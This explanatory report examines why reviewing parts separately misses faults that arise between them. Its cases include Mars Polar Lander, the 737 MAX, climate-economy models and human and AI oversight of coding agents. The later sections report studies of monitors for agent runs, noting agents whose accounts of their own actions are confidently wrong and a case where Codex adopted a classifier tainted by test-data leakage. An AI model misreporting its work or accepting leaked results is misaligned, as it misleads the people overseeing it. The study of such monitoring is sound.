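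JPL's board said that the mechanical engineers may not have told the software team about the false signals, and that the software team may not have explained how its program would use them. The board thought repeating the 1998 test with the correct wiring might have revealed the problem. It also recommended that engineers responsible for a piece of hardware attend reviews of the software that uses it. The laboratory's principle was to "test as you fly", but the touchdown software had never been tested with the lander in its flight configuration.

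A test engineer working on the similar lander planned for 2001 exposed the fault by accident. The engineer pressed a touchdown simulation button too early, let go at once, and was surprised when the engines shut down. Spaceflight Now reported that the sensors on that lander tripped in four of five leg deployments.

Nobody has confirmed that an early engine shutdown destroyed Mars Polar Lander, because the lander sent no data during its descent. The board considered 33 possible failures and rated seven as plausible, including a loss of control from shifting fuel and a landing on ground too rough to survive. It had little doubt about the early shutdown but could not rule out the others. NASA's *Mars Program Independent Assessment Team Summary Report* (2000) notes that the lander may never have reached the stage when its engines fired. If it did, an early shutdown was almost certain. Later tests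 established that the approved lander contained the fault, so the uncertainty matters less for judging the reviews than for explaining the loss.

### What three failures can and can't establish

Investigators wrote these reports because something had gone wrong, so the cases don't show how often component review fails. Commercial aviation has an excellent record under a system that approves many changes and subsystems separately. The covering letter to JATR's findings gives a five-year worldwide average of one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights. US airlines had lost only one passenger in more than ten years.

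That record is better evidence for combining separate approvals with whole-aircraft tests than for either alone. Manufacturers fly the complete aircraft before certification, and those flights exposed the 737 MAX's behaviour near a stall. Aviation also has methods for certifying some modules separately under written conditions. Estimating how often interaction faults occur would take a different kind of study, such as one that counts how many factors combined to trigger each failure in a large set of records.

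NASA's assessment team compared three successful missions with three failed ones, which was better than studying failures alone. Mars Global Surveyor and Mars Pathfinder rigorously followed sound practice, including testing equipment as it would fly, and both succeeded. Mars Polar Lander, the two small Deep Space 2 probes that travelled with it, and its sister craft, Mars Climate Orbiter, departed significantly from sound practice in their analysis, testing and reviews, and all were lost. Deep Space 1 succeeded even though its record of following sound practice was mixed.

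The comparison covers only six missions, which also differed in other ways. Pathfinder cost about $200 million to develop. The project that built both the Polar Lander and the Climate Orbiter had about $190 million for two spacecraft with roughly three times as much science. The team considered that budget at least 30 per cent too small. The managers of the failed missions were also less experienced than those of Global Surveyor and Pathfinder. The comparison can't separate the effect of incomplete testing from that of underfunding in general.

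Staff were under strain in two of the three cases. Many of the Polar Lander's developers worked 60 hours a week for long periods, a few worked 80, and several key technical areas each depended on one person. JPL blamed these conditions for a breakdown in communication between groups. An FAA office of 45 people, including 24 engineers, oversaw about 1,500 people at Boeing who did certification work on the FAA's behalf. JATR also reported signs of undue pressure on the Boeing engineers who did this work. With more time and staff, the same division of labour might have produced a better result.

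However, poor communication and coupling are compatible explanations. The lack of communication between the leg engineers and the programmers mattered because the software depended on how the legs behaved. If their work had been independent, the two groups could have safely ignored each other. Coupling determines which conversations a project needs, and pressure makes people more likely to skip them.

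A review of the whole might also have failed. The 50 JPL experts reviewed the entire descent and identified the right failure two days before the landing, but they dismissed it because they relied on an incorrect description of how the software was supposed to work. Someone who reviews a whole plan from summaries of its parts can make the same mistake.

### Interaction faults and plain omissions

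Some of the failures had little to do with coupling. Mars Climate Orbiter, lost ten weeks before the Polar Lander, is the plainest example. It was lost because Lockheed Martin supplied navigation data in English units when the specification required metric units. The two sides had already agreed how to connect their work, so anyone who compared the data with the specification could have found the error.

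Coupling explains only part of the Polar Lander case. A clerk who knew nothing about landers could have found the missing sentence by comparing the two sets of requirements line by line. The decision not to repeat a test that had used faulty wiring was also a simple lapse. But coupling does explain why the omission was so hard for the software team to notice. The specification looked complete, the program met it, and only somebody who knew about the jolt from the legs had reason to ask about brief false signals. The original requirement didn't help, because it didn't state what it was meant to prevent.

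Starliner had one fault of each kind. The timer error lay between the rocket and the capsule. The other fault was in the software for disposing of the service module, which the capsule discards before returning to Earth. Weitering describes it as an incorrect mapping of thruster valves that could have caused a collision. Engineers found and corrected it during the mission, when the timer failure prompted them to recheck the software for other phases. A more careful review of that phase alone might therefore have caught it.

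The 737 MAX offers the best evidence of an interaction fault, because Boeing and the FAA had followed the rule for changed products and still missed the danger. But a reviewer who saw only MCAS could still have objected to part of its design. The software did not compare several sensors before acting, and it had no limit on its authority that matched the hazard. JATR found that the design had not followed Boeing's own instructions, which called for engineers to remove a hazard, or add protective features and warnings, before relying on pilots to handle it.

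A strict rule for each component can therefore prevent some interaction faults that nobody has foreseen. If software may never move the stabilizer based on a single sensor, its reviewer doesn't need to work out every way a false reading could affect a busy crew. The rule provides a safety margin, like the spare capacity in a 7 MW depot connection. It requires extra sensors or a less capable function, and it protects only against the kind of failure its writers had in mind.

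### Human organisations and AI authors

Each of the Polar Lander's engineers knew part of the problem. A single AI model could read the leg test report and the software specification in one session, and might immediately detect the mismatch between them. Plans written this way may contain fewer faults caused by departments not talking to each other. But the model would need to have the test report, and the report would need to describe the false signals. The coding agent that missed another team's network rules did not have the information it needed.

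The advantage also shrinks when developers divide the writing among many copies of a model, as Sumner did with Bun. Each copy then handles one part of the job, as a department would, and somebody has to decide what information the copies share. Human reviewers, unlike AI agents, get tired, and faster writing gives them more to read.

The engineers also left dated tests, attendance lists and lettered revisions, so investigators could establish that the last safety analysis of MCAS covered Revision C and that the low-speed settings first appeared in Revision D. A reviewer with the same records could have asked why the analysis stopped at C. An AI system, by contrast, can rewrite an entire plan after every comment, and reviewers won't know which of their approvals still apply unless somebody keeps the old versions and compares them.

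## What do criticisms of climate-economy models teach about judging coupled modules?

An integrated assessment model combines the economy, energy or land use, and the climate in one calculation, and governments use the results to judge climate policy. Its modules draw on different sciences, so a specialist can review each one. But nobody can test the whole model directly, because much of its output concerns damage a century or more away. Economists have argued for years about whether to trust the results.

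### How DICE puts a price on a tonne of carbon dioxide

The economist William Nordhaus developed one of the first of these models in the early 1990s. It is called DICE, for Dynamic Integrated Climate and Economy. Nordhaus (2017), in *Integrated Assessment Models of Climate Change*, describes the chain that such models represent, from economic activity to emissions, climate and the effects on people and nature. In DICE the chain closes into a loop:

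1. The economy produces output, and production causes emissions.
2. Emissions build up in the atmosphere and warm the planet.
3. Warming causes damage.
4. Damage reduces output, which leaves less to invest and changes later emissions.

The third step is a single equation. Warming of T degrees leaves the economy with a share L of its output, where L = 1/(1 + π₁T + π₂T²), and the modeller chooses π₁ and π₂.

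The social cost of carbon is the value today of all the future consumption that people lose because of one more tonne of carbon dioxide. A modeller can estimate it by running the model with and without the extra tonne. Roughly, it is a sum over future years t:

social cost of carbon = Σ (extra warming in year t) × (damage per extra degree in year t) ÷ (1 + R)^t

R is the discount rate, which reduces the weight of later losses.

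The middle factor depends on other modules. Suppose damage is 0.25 per cent of output multiplied by the square of the warming, which gives 1 per cent at 2 °C and 4 per cent at 4 °C. Another tenth of a degree then costs about 0.1 per cent of output at 2 °C of warming and about 0.2 per cent at 4 °C. A specialist reviewing the damage equation can't calculate what a tonne of emissions costs without a temperature from the climate module and a figure for output from the economic module.

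The social cost of carbon therefore changes with the emissions path even when every equation stays the same. *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon*, which uses the 2023 version of DICE, reports a cost of $66 per tonne in the baseline projection but $50 under the model's optimal policy, because that path leads to less damage. Under a 2 °C limit the figure is $76, because a strict limit acts like a damage equation that rises sharply at 2 °C.

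Errors in the three factors multiply. If each could be out by a factor of two, their product could be out by a factor of eight. Independent errors will often partly cancel, but a shared cause could make all three factors too high or all too low.

Economists often calculate the discount rate as R = δ + ηg, where g is the growth rate of consumption per person, δ is the discount applied to welfare only because it comes later, and η reflects how much less an extra dollar matters to richer people. Nordhaus used 1.5 per cent for δ and 2 for η, which gives 5.5 per cent if consumption per person grows at 2 per cent a year. Nicholas Stern, who led a 2007 review for the British government, used roughly 0 and 1, which gives about 2 per cent at the same growth rate. A loss of $1,000 in a hundred years is worth about $5 today at Nordhaus's rate and $138 at Stern's.

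A working group of US government agencies had to produce an official figure from 2010 onwards. Metcalf and Stock (2017), in *Integrated Assessment Models and the Social Cost of Carbon*, describe how it did so. The group ran DICE and two similar models, FUND and PAGE, on five scenarios for population, growth and emissions. It drew 10,000 values for how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide. That made 150,000 runs for each discount rate, which the group averaged with equal weight for every model and scenario. The results for a tonne emitted in 2020, in 2007 dollars, were:

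| Discount rate | 2010 estimate | 2016 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $7 | $12 |
| 3% | $26 | $42 |
| 2.5% | $42 | $62 |

DICE, FUND and PAGE are cost-benefit models, which compare the damage from warming with the cost of preventing it. Process-based models represent energy and land use in detail, usually leave out future climate damage, and calculate the cheapest way to meet a target such as 2 °C. Wilson, Guivarch and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating process-based integrated assessment models of climate change mitigation*, argue that reviewers face different problems in each kind. A cost-benefit model may fit in a spreadsheet, so reviewers can easily see how it reaches its answer, but its assumptions are harder to defend. A process-based model can be so large that outsiders struggle to see why it produced a particular result.

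### Pindyck's criticism and the modellers' replies

The MIT economist Robert Pindyck calls climate-economy models "close to useless" for policy analysis in *Climate Change Policy* (2013). He argues that modellers can get almost any answer they want because they choose inputs such as the discount rate with few constraints. He also argues that we can learn nothing useful from the models about climate catastrophes, which he considers the main reason for strict policy.

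He is most critical of the damage equation, which he says has no basis in theory or data. Modellers choose its numbers to match a common belief that a few degrees of warming would cost a few per cent of output. That leaves its shape open. The next table compares an equation based on the square of the warming with one based on its cube, both set to lose 2 per cent of output at 3 °C:

| Warming | Loss with the square | Loss with the cube |
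|---|---|---|
| 2 °C | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| 3 °C | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 4 °C | 3.5% | 4.6% |
| 6 °C | 7.5% | 14.0% |

A reviewer would have little reason to prefer either damage equation for warming up to 4 °C, so whether the choice matters depends on the climate module. Climate sensitivity is the warming that eventually follows a doubling of carbon dioxide. A simple formula for it is λ₀/(1 − f), where λ₀ is the warming without feedbacks, about 1.2 °C, and f is the strength of the feedbacks. The planet warms by 3 °C if f is 0.6 and by 6 °C if f is 0.8. One reviewer might accept either value of f and another might accept either damage equation, but the combined loss after a doubling could range from 2 to 14 per cent.

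When Pindyck wrote, published estimates implied about a 5 per cent chance that climate sensitivity exceeds 7 °C. Climate scientists have since narrowed the range, and in 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) judged it very likely that sensitivity is between 2 and 5 °C. The narrower range makes the most extreme combinations less likely, but the damage equation is still a guess at high temperatures.

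He also found a circular reference. Nordhaus had supported his damage figures by citing an IPCC statement that 4 °C of warming might cost 1 to 5 per cent of output, and the IPCC had taken that range from a survey of integrated assessment models. A reviewer who checked DICE against the IPCC would have found agreement, but the two sources weren't independent.

Pindyck (2015) makes a criticism in *The Use and Misuse of Models for Climate Policy* that also applies to component review. He writes that the equations are hard to judge one at a time and "even harder to understand in terms of their interactions as a complete system". Running a model thousands of times with random inputs doesn't solve this, because every run uses the same equations. In the table above, randomly varying π₁ and π₂ would never turn the squared term into a cubed one.

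He proposes asking experts directly about catastrophes. They might give a 20 per cent chance of losing a tenth of output, a 10 per cent chance of losing 30 per cent and a 5 per cent chance of losing half, for an expected loss of 7.5 per cent. Dividing the present value of avoiding that loss by the emission cuts needed to avoid it gives a social cost of carbon. This calculation is easy to follow, but the experts still have to combine warming, damage and adaptation in their heads, so nobody else can review how they did it.

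Metcalf and Stock reply that regulators need a figure for the value of lower emissions, and that leaving it out amounts to choosing zero. In 2008 a federal appeals court rejected fuel economy standards partly because the regulator had left it out. Metcalf and Stock expect better data on climate damage to narrow the uncertainty, and would rather keep updating the models than abandon them. Weyant (2017), in *Some Contributions of Integrated Assessment Models of Global Climate Change*, attributes much of the uncertainty to gaps in the science, which would affect any method. *The Role of Uncertainty in Controlling Climate Change* describes models that include uncertainty from the start, and doing so can significantly change the best policy.

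These are good reasons to have an official figure, but a legal need for a number doesn't make it accurate. However, the evidence is against one of Pindyck's claims, that the discount rate almost settles the social cost of carbon and the choice of model hardly matters. Metcalf and Stock found striking differences among the government's three models, with FUND consistently giving lower damage. They also cite a 2009 National Research Council study in which lowering the discount rate from 4.5 to 1.5 per cent raised the cost from $1 to $10 a tonne with low damage, and from $10 to $100 with higher damage. In those figures, assuming higher damage raises the cost tenfold, as much as lowering the discount rate does.

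### Four modules and the links between them

The working group asked the US National Academies how to improve its estimate. The Academies' report, *Valuing Climate Damages* (2017), advised the group to stop averaging three complete models. Even when the group gave all three the same climate sensitivity, their climate modules responded differently because their developers had made uncoordinated choices. An average of those choices doesn't represent what scientists are unsure about.

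The committee recommended a single framework with four modules. The first projects population, output and emissions, the second calculates the resulting warming and sea level rise, the third estimates the damage, and the fourth discounts it. Experts in each field could then review the module they understood, and everyone could see what passed between modules.

This is a form of component review, and the committee named its main risk as missing the feedbacks and interactions that cross the boundaries. The framework covers some links and leaves others for later:

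| Link | Treatment in the framework |
|---|---|
| Emissions affect the climate | Included |
| Population and output affect the damage | Included |
| Economic growth affects the discount rate | Recommended for future estimates |
| Damage reduces output and so changes emissions | Possible addition |
| Damage in one sector or region affects another | Needs more research |

Linking the discount rate to growth can greatly change the estimated present value of climate damage. Suppose the world produces $100 trillion a year and climate change will cost it 3 per cent of output a century from now. If the economy grows at 2.5 per cent a year, that loss is about $35 trillion, and if it grows at 0.5 per cent, it is about $5 trillion. With a fixed discount rate of 3 per cent, the losses are worth $1.8 trillion and $0.26 trillion today, so the loss in the faster-growing economy counts about seven times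 as much. If the discount rate is instead 1 per cent plus the growth rate, both losses are worth about $1.1 trillion. The specialists on growth and on discounting could each defend their own module and still get the present value wrong if the discounting module didn't use the growth module's rate.

The fourth link in the table closes the loop in DICE, but the government's estimates largely left it out. The working group supplied emissions to all three models from outside, and output to two of them, so damage had little effect on emissions or output. The last link may be harder to add. In a hotter, drier region, for example, farms, power stations and households may compete for the same water, raising the price of food and electricity. The committee noted that many studies examine such effects one at a time and may miss interactions among them.

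A team led by the research institute Resources for the Future carried out much of this advice. In *Comprehensive Evidence Implies a Higher Social Cost of CO₂*, Rennert, Errickson and colleagues (2022) estimated the cost of a tonne of CO₂ at $185, compared with the government's $51 at the time. Their model, GIVE, has new modules for all four steps, counts deaths from heat and cold as damage, and ties the discount rate to uncertain economic growth.

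Part of the increase comes from a lower discount rate rather than from new science about the climate or its effects. The government's figure used a rate of 3 per cent, while the $185 uses a starting rate of 2 per cent. With a starting rate of 3 per cent, GIVE produces $80. The new modules therefore seem to add $29 and the lower rate $105. But if the effects of the two changes multiply, lowering the rate first would have raised the old figure to about $118, and the new modules would then have added $67. How much of the increase is attributed to a module can therefore depend on the order in which researchers make the changes.

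### What happens when researchers replace a module

Replacing one module and rerunning the model shows how much the result depends on it. In *Are economists getting climate dynamics right and does it matter?*, Dietz, van der Ploeg and colleagues (2021) did this with the climate modules of economists' models. Changing the climate module while keeping the economic side the same significantly changed the optimal level of emissions. They also found that economists' climate modules put far too long a delay between emissions and warming, and mostly leave out feedbacks in which warming makes land and oceans absorb less carbon dioxide. Both errors make the recommended carbon price too low.

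The delay also makes the discount rate look more important than it is. Suppose an emission causes a single loss of $500:

| Loss arrives after | Value today at 3% | Value today at 5% | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | $372 | $307 | 1.2 |
| 50 years | $114 | $44 | 2.6 |

The climate module's long delay leads people who disagree about discounting to very different answers. They may conclude that the dispute is mostly about ethics, although part of it comes from the climate module. A climate scientist who checked only how much warming the module eventually produces would have no reason to worry about a delay of a few decades, because the delay matters only when another module discounts the result.

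One module can also mislead users in two ways. According to CESifo's summary of the study, some of the models overestimate warming, which makes the goals of the Paris Agreement falsely appear impossible to meet. A user might therefore see a carbon price that is too low and a climate target that looks impossible, without suspecting that the same module produced both.

Martin Hänsel and colleagues updated DICE in a 2020 paper in *Nature Climate Change*. In Nordhaus's version, the best policy let the planet warm by 3.5 °C by 2100. They corrected the model's carbon cycle and temperature response, used newer estimates of damage, and replaced Nordhaus's discounting with the views of a range of experts. With these changes, the best policy in the same basic model kept warming within the UN's 2 °C limit under about three-quarters of the experts' views, and within its 1.5 °C limit under about a third.

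These studies show that a modest change in one module can reverse a recommendation, so a reviewer needs to know how the recommendation depends on a module before deciding how closely to check it. The new answers may not be right, since the newer modules may have faults of their own and the damage estimates remain disputed. Calel and Stainforth (2017), in *On the Physics of Three Integrated Assessment Models*, make that dependence easier to trace by separating the physical assumptions in such models from the economic ones.

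### Can anyone trace an error to one module?

The philosophers Johannes Lenhard and Eric Winsberg argued in 2010 that it may be extremely difficult, or even impossible, to tell which part of a large climate model is responsible for a good or bad result. These models simulate the atmosphere, oceans, ice and land in far more detail than DICE does. Lenhard and Winsberg accept that the models have modules, but argue that the boundaries between them are blurred. Developers adjust the modules until they work well together, so one may contain a patch that makes up for a weakness in another. Later code also builds on early choices, making them hard to undo.

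If so, comparing a model with the weather record tests all of its modules at once. A mismatch doesn't show which module is wrong, and a more accurate module can make the whole model worse, just as correcting the forecast did in the hospital plan. Lenhard and Winsberg also expect models to keep disagreeing, since each has its own history of adjustments.

O'Loughlin (2023), in *Diagnosing errors in climate model intercomparisons*, objects that scientists do find the causes of errors, even in complicated comparisons of many models. He suggests that they rely on practical knowledge of how their models behave, much of it unwritten, and recommends that they record the errors they expect and build a shared list of known ones.

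*Fixing High-ECS Models* (2022) discusses several climate models in the IPCC's latest assessment whose climate sensitivity was outside the accepted range. One of them, the American model CESM2, had a sensitivity above 5 °C. When Jiang Zhu and colleagues ran it under ice age conditions, it made the planet much colder than the geological evidence indicates. They substituted different versions of the cloud code and traced the excess cooling to newly added parts. Removing an unsuitable limit on cloud ice and calculating the clouds in shorter time steps reduced the sensitivity to about 4 °C, and the model still reproduced twentieth-century warming.

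This counts against the claim that tracing errors is impossible, but the team needed older versions of the code to substitute and evidence from an ice age. The twentieth-century record couldn't have distinguished the two versions of the model, since both fitted it.

The replacement studies show that economic models are easier to take apart than climate models. But Dietz and colleagues could identify a faulty climate module only because they had detailed climate models to compare it with. Nobody has a similar standard for the damage caused by 6 °C of warming, so replacing the damage equation can show that it affects the results but not which version is correct.

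### Six ways to evaluate a model

Wilson and colleagues review six methods that researchers have used on process-based models. Most of them also apply to other coupled calculations.

| Method | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Historical simulation: run the model over a past period | Whether it reproduces what happened | Whether it does so for the right reasons, or will work in new conditions |
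| Near-term observation: compare old projections with later events | How the model handles recent changes | Whether its long-term trends are right |
| Stylised facts: look for broad historical patterns in the projections | Whether long-term behaviour is plausible | Which mechanism caused a mismatch |
| Model hierarchy: compare the model with simpler versions | Whether a few main mechanisms explain the result | Effects that the simpler versions leave out |
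| Model comparison: give several models the same assumptions | Which results survive differences in design | Whether the models agree because they share parts |
| Sensitivity analysis: change the inputs | Which inputs matter most | Whether the equations are right |

Modellers seldom run historical simulations of a whole model, although this looks like the most direct test. Most attempts cover one region or sector, such as energy use in American buildings from 1995 to 2010. In the cases that Wilson and colleagues describe, modellers then revised their assumptions to fit the past better, so they could no longer use the same record as an independent check. In one study of transport in Western Europe from 1970 to 2003, several combinations of settings could broadly reproduce energy demand.

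Near-term observations can mislead in a similar way. During the 2000s, projections of global emissions were at first too high because of the Asian financial crisis and a slow recovery in Russia. They then became too low as China burned more coal, until the 2008 financial crisis brought actual emissions back towards them. Someone who looked only at the end of the decade might have wrongly concluded that the models had predicted these events. More consistent errors are easier to learn from. For example, models repeatedly underestimated the growth of renewable energy, even when they assumed strict climate policy.

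A simpler model can help when a large one is too complicated to follow. SIMPLE, a model of world farming that includes only the main influences on cropland, reproduced broad trends in area, production, yield and price from 1961 to 2006. That gave researchers some confidence in the same basic ideas in larger models.

Sensitivity analysis often changes one input at a time and leaves the rest at their usual values. The pair checks on the bus depot missed the overload this way, and Wilson and colleagues say that changing one input at a time gives limited insight into how well a model represents the world. Other versions, including variance-based methods, change many inputs together but need more computing time.

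Wilson and colleagues call reviewing single modules a practical way to make results easier to interpret, and recommend combining methods so that each covers some of the others' weaknesses. They add that these methods don't make the models better at predicting the future, since the models are meant to explore what would follow from given assumptions.

### Fitted errors and related witnesses

An AI-generated plan often relies on a forecast fitted to past records, and that forecast can also contain errors that cancel out in those records. Suppose the depot's planner estimates that a bus travels 250 km a day and uses 1 kWh per km, when it actually travels 200 km and uses 1.25 kWh per km. Both come to 250 kWh, so the forecast matches last year's electricity bills. The city then adds 60 km to every route. The planner predicts that each bus will need 310 kWh, but it will actually need 325. With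 a charging window of 6.25 hours, the 5 MW connection can supply 312.5 kWh to each of the 100 buses, so the plan looks feasible but the buses can't fully recharge. The bills depend only on the product of distance and energy use per km, so a reviewer would have needed distance readings from the buses to check the two estimates separately.

Shared assumptions are harder to find because they can look like independent support. In DICE, the modeller's figure, the IPCC's figure and the survey behind it seemed to confirm one another until Pindyck traced the citations. The same could happen if an AI planner took its construction costs from an industry guide and a reviewer checked them against a database that had copied the guide. Asking where each confirming figure came from takes less work than reviewing the whole plan and doesn't require any knowledge of construction.

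A related mistake is to treat a large number of model runs as independent evidence. The IPCC's 2018 report on 1.5 °C of warming drew on 411 scenarios from only 10 models. *Energy systems in scenarios at net-zero CO2 emissions* analyses 177 of the scenarios in that report's database and warns that they are "not truly independent", since seven main models produced them all. Wilson and colleagues advise caution when models that share components or approaches agree, and mention a risk of groupthink when researchers remove results that look out of line. The government's 150,000 runs varied many inputs but used only three damage modules.

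A planner that tests the depot on 10,000 simulated nights has the same limitation. If the simulator always spreads the charging evenly but the real software sometimes doesn't, all 10,000 passes share one hidden assumption, just as the ten safety papers do. Even a few hundred nights on a second simulator, built by another team from different data, would be better evidence.

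## Do human reviewers notice interaction faults, and does AI authorship make it harder?

A good simulator helps only if somebody thinks to simulate the right combination of events, and if a plan has no simulator, only its readers can catch its faults. Researchers have run experiments on reviewers for decades, but they have mostly counted all kinds of faults together. The evidence about interaction faults is therefore indirect, and some of it comes from AI reviewers rather than people.

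### Splitting a code change before review

Developers often complain about pull requests that combine separate changes. Di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues (2019), in *The effects of change decomposition on code review*, tested whether splitting such pull requests helps reviewers. They recruited 12 professional developers and 16 graduate students to review two changes, totalling about 100 lines, to a small arcade game written in Java. One change gave an enemy new behaviour, and the other moved a method that all the enemies used into their shared parent class. Half the participants received both changes in one pull request, and the other half received them in separate pull requests. The researchers had planted three defects, so each group of 14 had 42 chances in total to find a defect.

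| | One pull request | Two pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Planted defects found | 20 of 42 | 17 of 42 |
| False alarms | 6 | 1 |
| Suggested improvements | 7 | 19 |
| Average review time | 14.2 minutes | 13.4 minutes |

Both groups missed more than half of the defects. Only the difference in false alarms was statistically significant, and the researchers did not adjust for running several tests. A rough calculation from the published averages and spreads suggests that splitting could have led reviewers to find anywhere from half as many defects to a quarter more.

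In screen recordings, reviewers with the split change opened more of the related files to see how each piece fitted in, which may explain why they raised fewer false alarms. One reviewer in the other group missed such a connection and wrongly objected that only one class used a certain method, when other enemy classes used it too. Smaller pieces may therefore encourage reviewers to look at the surrounding code, at least when they can easily open the rest of the program.

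In component review, someone else often reviews the other components. In this experiment, every participant saw both changes and could open any file in the project, and a tidy developer would have separated the two changes anyway. The experiment also measured faults in general rather than interaction faults specifically. Di Biase and colleagues did not report whether anyone needed to see both changes to notice any of the three defects. Their advice to keep unrelated changes apart is sensible, but it doesn't justify dividing related ones.

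### Reading one document from several perspectives

Reviewers can also divide the work by having each person read the whole document but look for something different. Adam Porter, Lawrence Votta and Victor Basili tested this in 1995 with 48 graduate students, who inspected software requirements in teams of three. Some students used their own judgement and some used a general checklist. Others followed a scenario, a set of instructions for finding one class of fault, such as inconsistent data types. The students with scenarios had a fault detection rate about 35 per cent higher than the others. They were better at finding the faults their scenario covered and no worse at finding other faults. Students with the checklist did no better than those using their own judgement.

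The teams then met to combine their findings, but the meetings produced no net gain because the teams dropped about as many genuine faults as they added. This suggests that separate reviewers may not discover interaction faults by talking to one another. However, the students had all read the same document, so they had less to tell each other than people who each hold a different part of a plan. The engineers who knew about the Polar Lander's legs, for example, had specific information to give the programmers.

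Basili and other colleagues ran a related experiment with professional developers at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center in 1996. Each developer read requirements as a tester, a designer or a user would. This worked better than the developers' usual technique where the difference was statistically significant, but it seemed to help more with general documents than with NASA's own. Experienced engineers may already have had good ways of reading documents from their own field.

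Both experiments measured faults in general too. Checking data types for consistency means comparing different parts of a document, so some of the faults must have been interaction faults of order two, but the overall rates do not show how many. The choice of perspective would also matter a great deal. A reader of the bus depot plan acting as the night manager in January would have to consider the energy use, the charging window and the grid connection together. A reader acting as the electrical engineer might look only at the connection and approve it.

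### How developers check software agents

Experiments like these show what people can do when a researcher asks them to look for faults. Working developers have other things to do. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who used software agents at work, 12 of them at the researchers' own company. Most were experienced programmers, and nearly all used agents several times a week. The interviews revealed four forms of oversight:

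| Form of oversight | What the developers did | What made it difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Control in advance | Wrote standing instructions and listed forbidden actions | They knew little about how the agent worked and felt they had little control |
| Planning with the agent | Drafted and revised plans, and split up tasks | They couldn't tell how much detail the agent needed |
| Monitoring during the work | Rarely did this, apart from glancing at logs | The agent's account of its actions could be confidently wrong |
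| Review afterwards | Read the changes and ran tests | The code was unfamiliar, and every fix meant reviewing it again |

Many of these difficulties come from coupling, although the developers didn't use the word. They tried to give agents small, separately testable tasks with few side effects. One warned that an agent without enough context would build something "not well integrated with the rest of the application". The same developer had seen agents make an important technical decision in one part of a project, forget it, and make a different decision elsewhere hours later. Either decision might have worked if applied throughout the project, so a reviewer would have needed to look at both parts to notice the conflict.

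Fixing an error could also undo earlier reviews. When a developer asked an agent to correct something, the agent might change several other places, so the developer felt obliged to reread everything. This is the same problem as reopening approvals after somebody corrects a forecast, except that a developer using an agent may have to repeat the review several times in an afternoon.

The developers coped by taking four shortcuts. They treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done, took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, skimmed summaries and outputs for problems, and trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know. These shortcuts save a lot of reading but are poorly suited to catching interaction faults. A plan may not mention the link between components that causes a fault, and tests cover only the combinations somebody thought of. One developer asked two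 agents the same question and felt more confident if they agreed, but agreement is weak evidence if both make the same assumption.

Another practice focused better on the links between components. A developer working on large pull requests asked the agent to diagram how data flowed through the code, then checked that the important components were present and properly connected. However, an agent that overlooked a link in the code could also leave it out of the diagram. Another developer took no shortcuts when the code would become part of a larger system, reading and approving every line.

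Dhanorkar and colleagues relied on participants' accounts of their own habits and did not count the faults participants missed. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, when participants mostly gave agents small tasks. Agents now work for much longer without help. Developers may have become more careful as a result, or they may just have more output to skim.

### Monitors for long agent runs

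A long agent run leaves a record of messages, commands and file changes that few users will read in full. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested AI monitors that pick out the decisions a user should check and point to the evidence. Their method sorts the record into behaviours, each linking what the user asked for, what the agent did and how it responded. A program then groups related behaviours, adds the connections between them and gives the monitor the organised record.

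The researchers built three sets of 100 test cases:

- They deleted 484 requirements from the documents for various programs, and the monitor had to find behaviour in the code that the documents no longer specified.
- They made five changes to each of another 100 programs so that the code no longer did what its documents described, although the existing tests still passed.
- They took real sessions in which a user later objected to something, and the monitor had to find the decision in question from the earlier record.

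Organising the evidence helped most of the eight models tested. On the changed programs, GPT-5.6 Sol's score for locating the altered code rose from 0.46 to 0.67 out of 1. In the real sessions, the share of cases in which it cited at least one correct piece of evidence rose only from 55 to 61 per cent. Longer sessions were harder. When the evidence was not organised, three models averaged 67 per cent on this measure for the shortest third of the sessions and 42 per cent for the longest third.

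Sun and colleagues checked whether three of the monitors had seen the relevant evidence when they failed. They had in 69 to 81 per cent of the failures analysed on the two sets of programs, and in every failure in the real sessions. Like the programmers in Ought's relay, the monitors missed the meaning of what they had read. Giving a reviewer all the components of a plan may therefore fail too, if the reviewer doesn't work out what they imply together.

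Most of this evidence concerns faults that are visible one at a time. For each changed behaviour, the researchers wrote a test that passed on the original program and failed after the change, whether the change was made alone or with the other four. This is a good way to ensure the benchmark's answers are correct, but it excludes changes that cause problems only in combination.

Interaction faults do appear in the five case studies at the end of the paper. In one, OpenAI's coding agent Codex had to choose the best version of a classifier. One version added 80 training examples, eight of which were altered copies of records in the test set. Those eight might have been harmless with a different test set, but here they leaked test data into training. The version scored 90 out of 120, compared with 86 for the original, and Codex adopted it when working normally. When Codex used a review procedure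 based on the new method, it traced the examples to their source and kept the original.

In another case, an error made the agent switch to a fallback that used one stream of random numbers for all 24 problems, while the saved baseline had used a separate stream for each. Both programs ran, but their results were no longer directly comparable. Again, Codex noticed the mismatch only with the review procedure. The researchers ran each case once with the procedure and once without, so these examples show that an AI reviewer can catch such faults but not how reliably.

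No human reviewers took part in the benchmark comparisons, so the results don't show whether people would make better decisions with a monitor's help. False alarms could limit that help, because a user still has to read whatever the monitor flags. In a test on 50 harmless examples from real sessions, GPT-5.6 Luna flagged 84 per cent of them even with the organised evidence, while GLM-5.3 flagged 16 per cent.

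### One chapter of a nuclear safety analysis

Outside software, the documents that people need to approve can be much more consequential. A documented safety analysis describes a nuclear facility, its hazards and the systems that control them. *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis* (Sinha Roy, Sandhu and colleagues, February 2026) describes a trial at Idaho National Laboratory in which a Microsoft document tool running GPT-4o drafted one chapter about a hypothetical gas-cooled reactor in the laboratory's test facility. The chapter described the plant in general terms and summarized the case for its safety. Nuclear safety analysts then reviewed the draft.

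The analysts considered the draft an incomplete but useful start, and estimated that it would save about half the time needed to write the analysis by hand. They also found many faults. The draft included emergency cooling and boric acid systems that belong to other kinds of reactor. It gave a thermal power of 600 megawatts, although the facility can host reactors of at most 20 megawatts. It also contained fragments of conversation between the AI agents. A knowledgeable reader can find each of these faults by reading a single passage.

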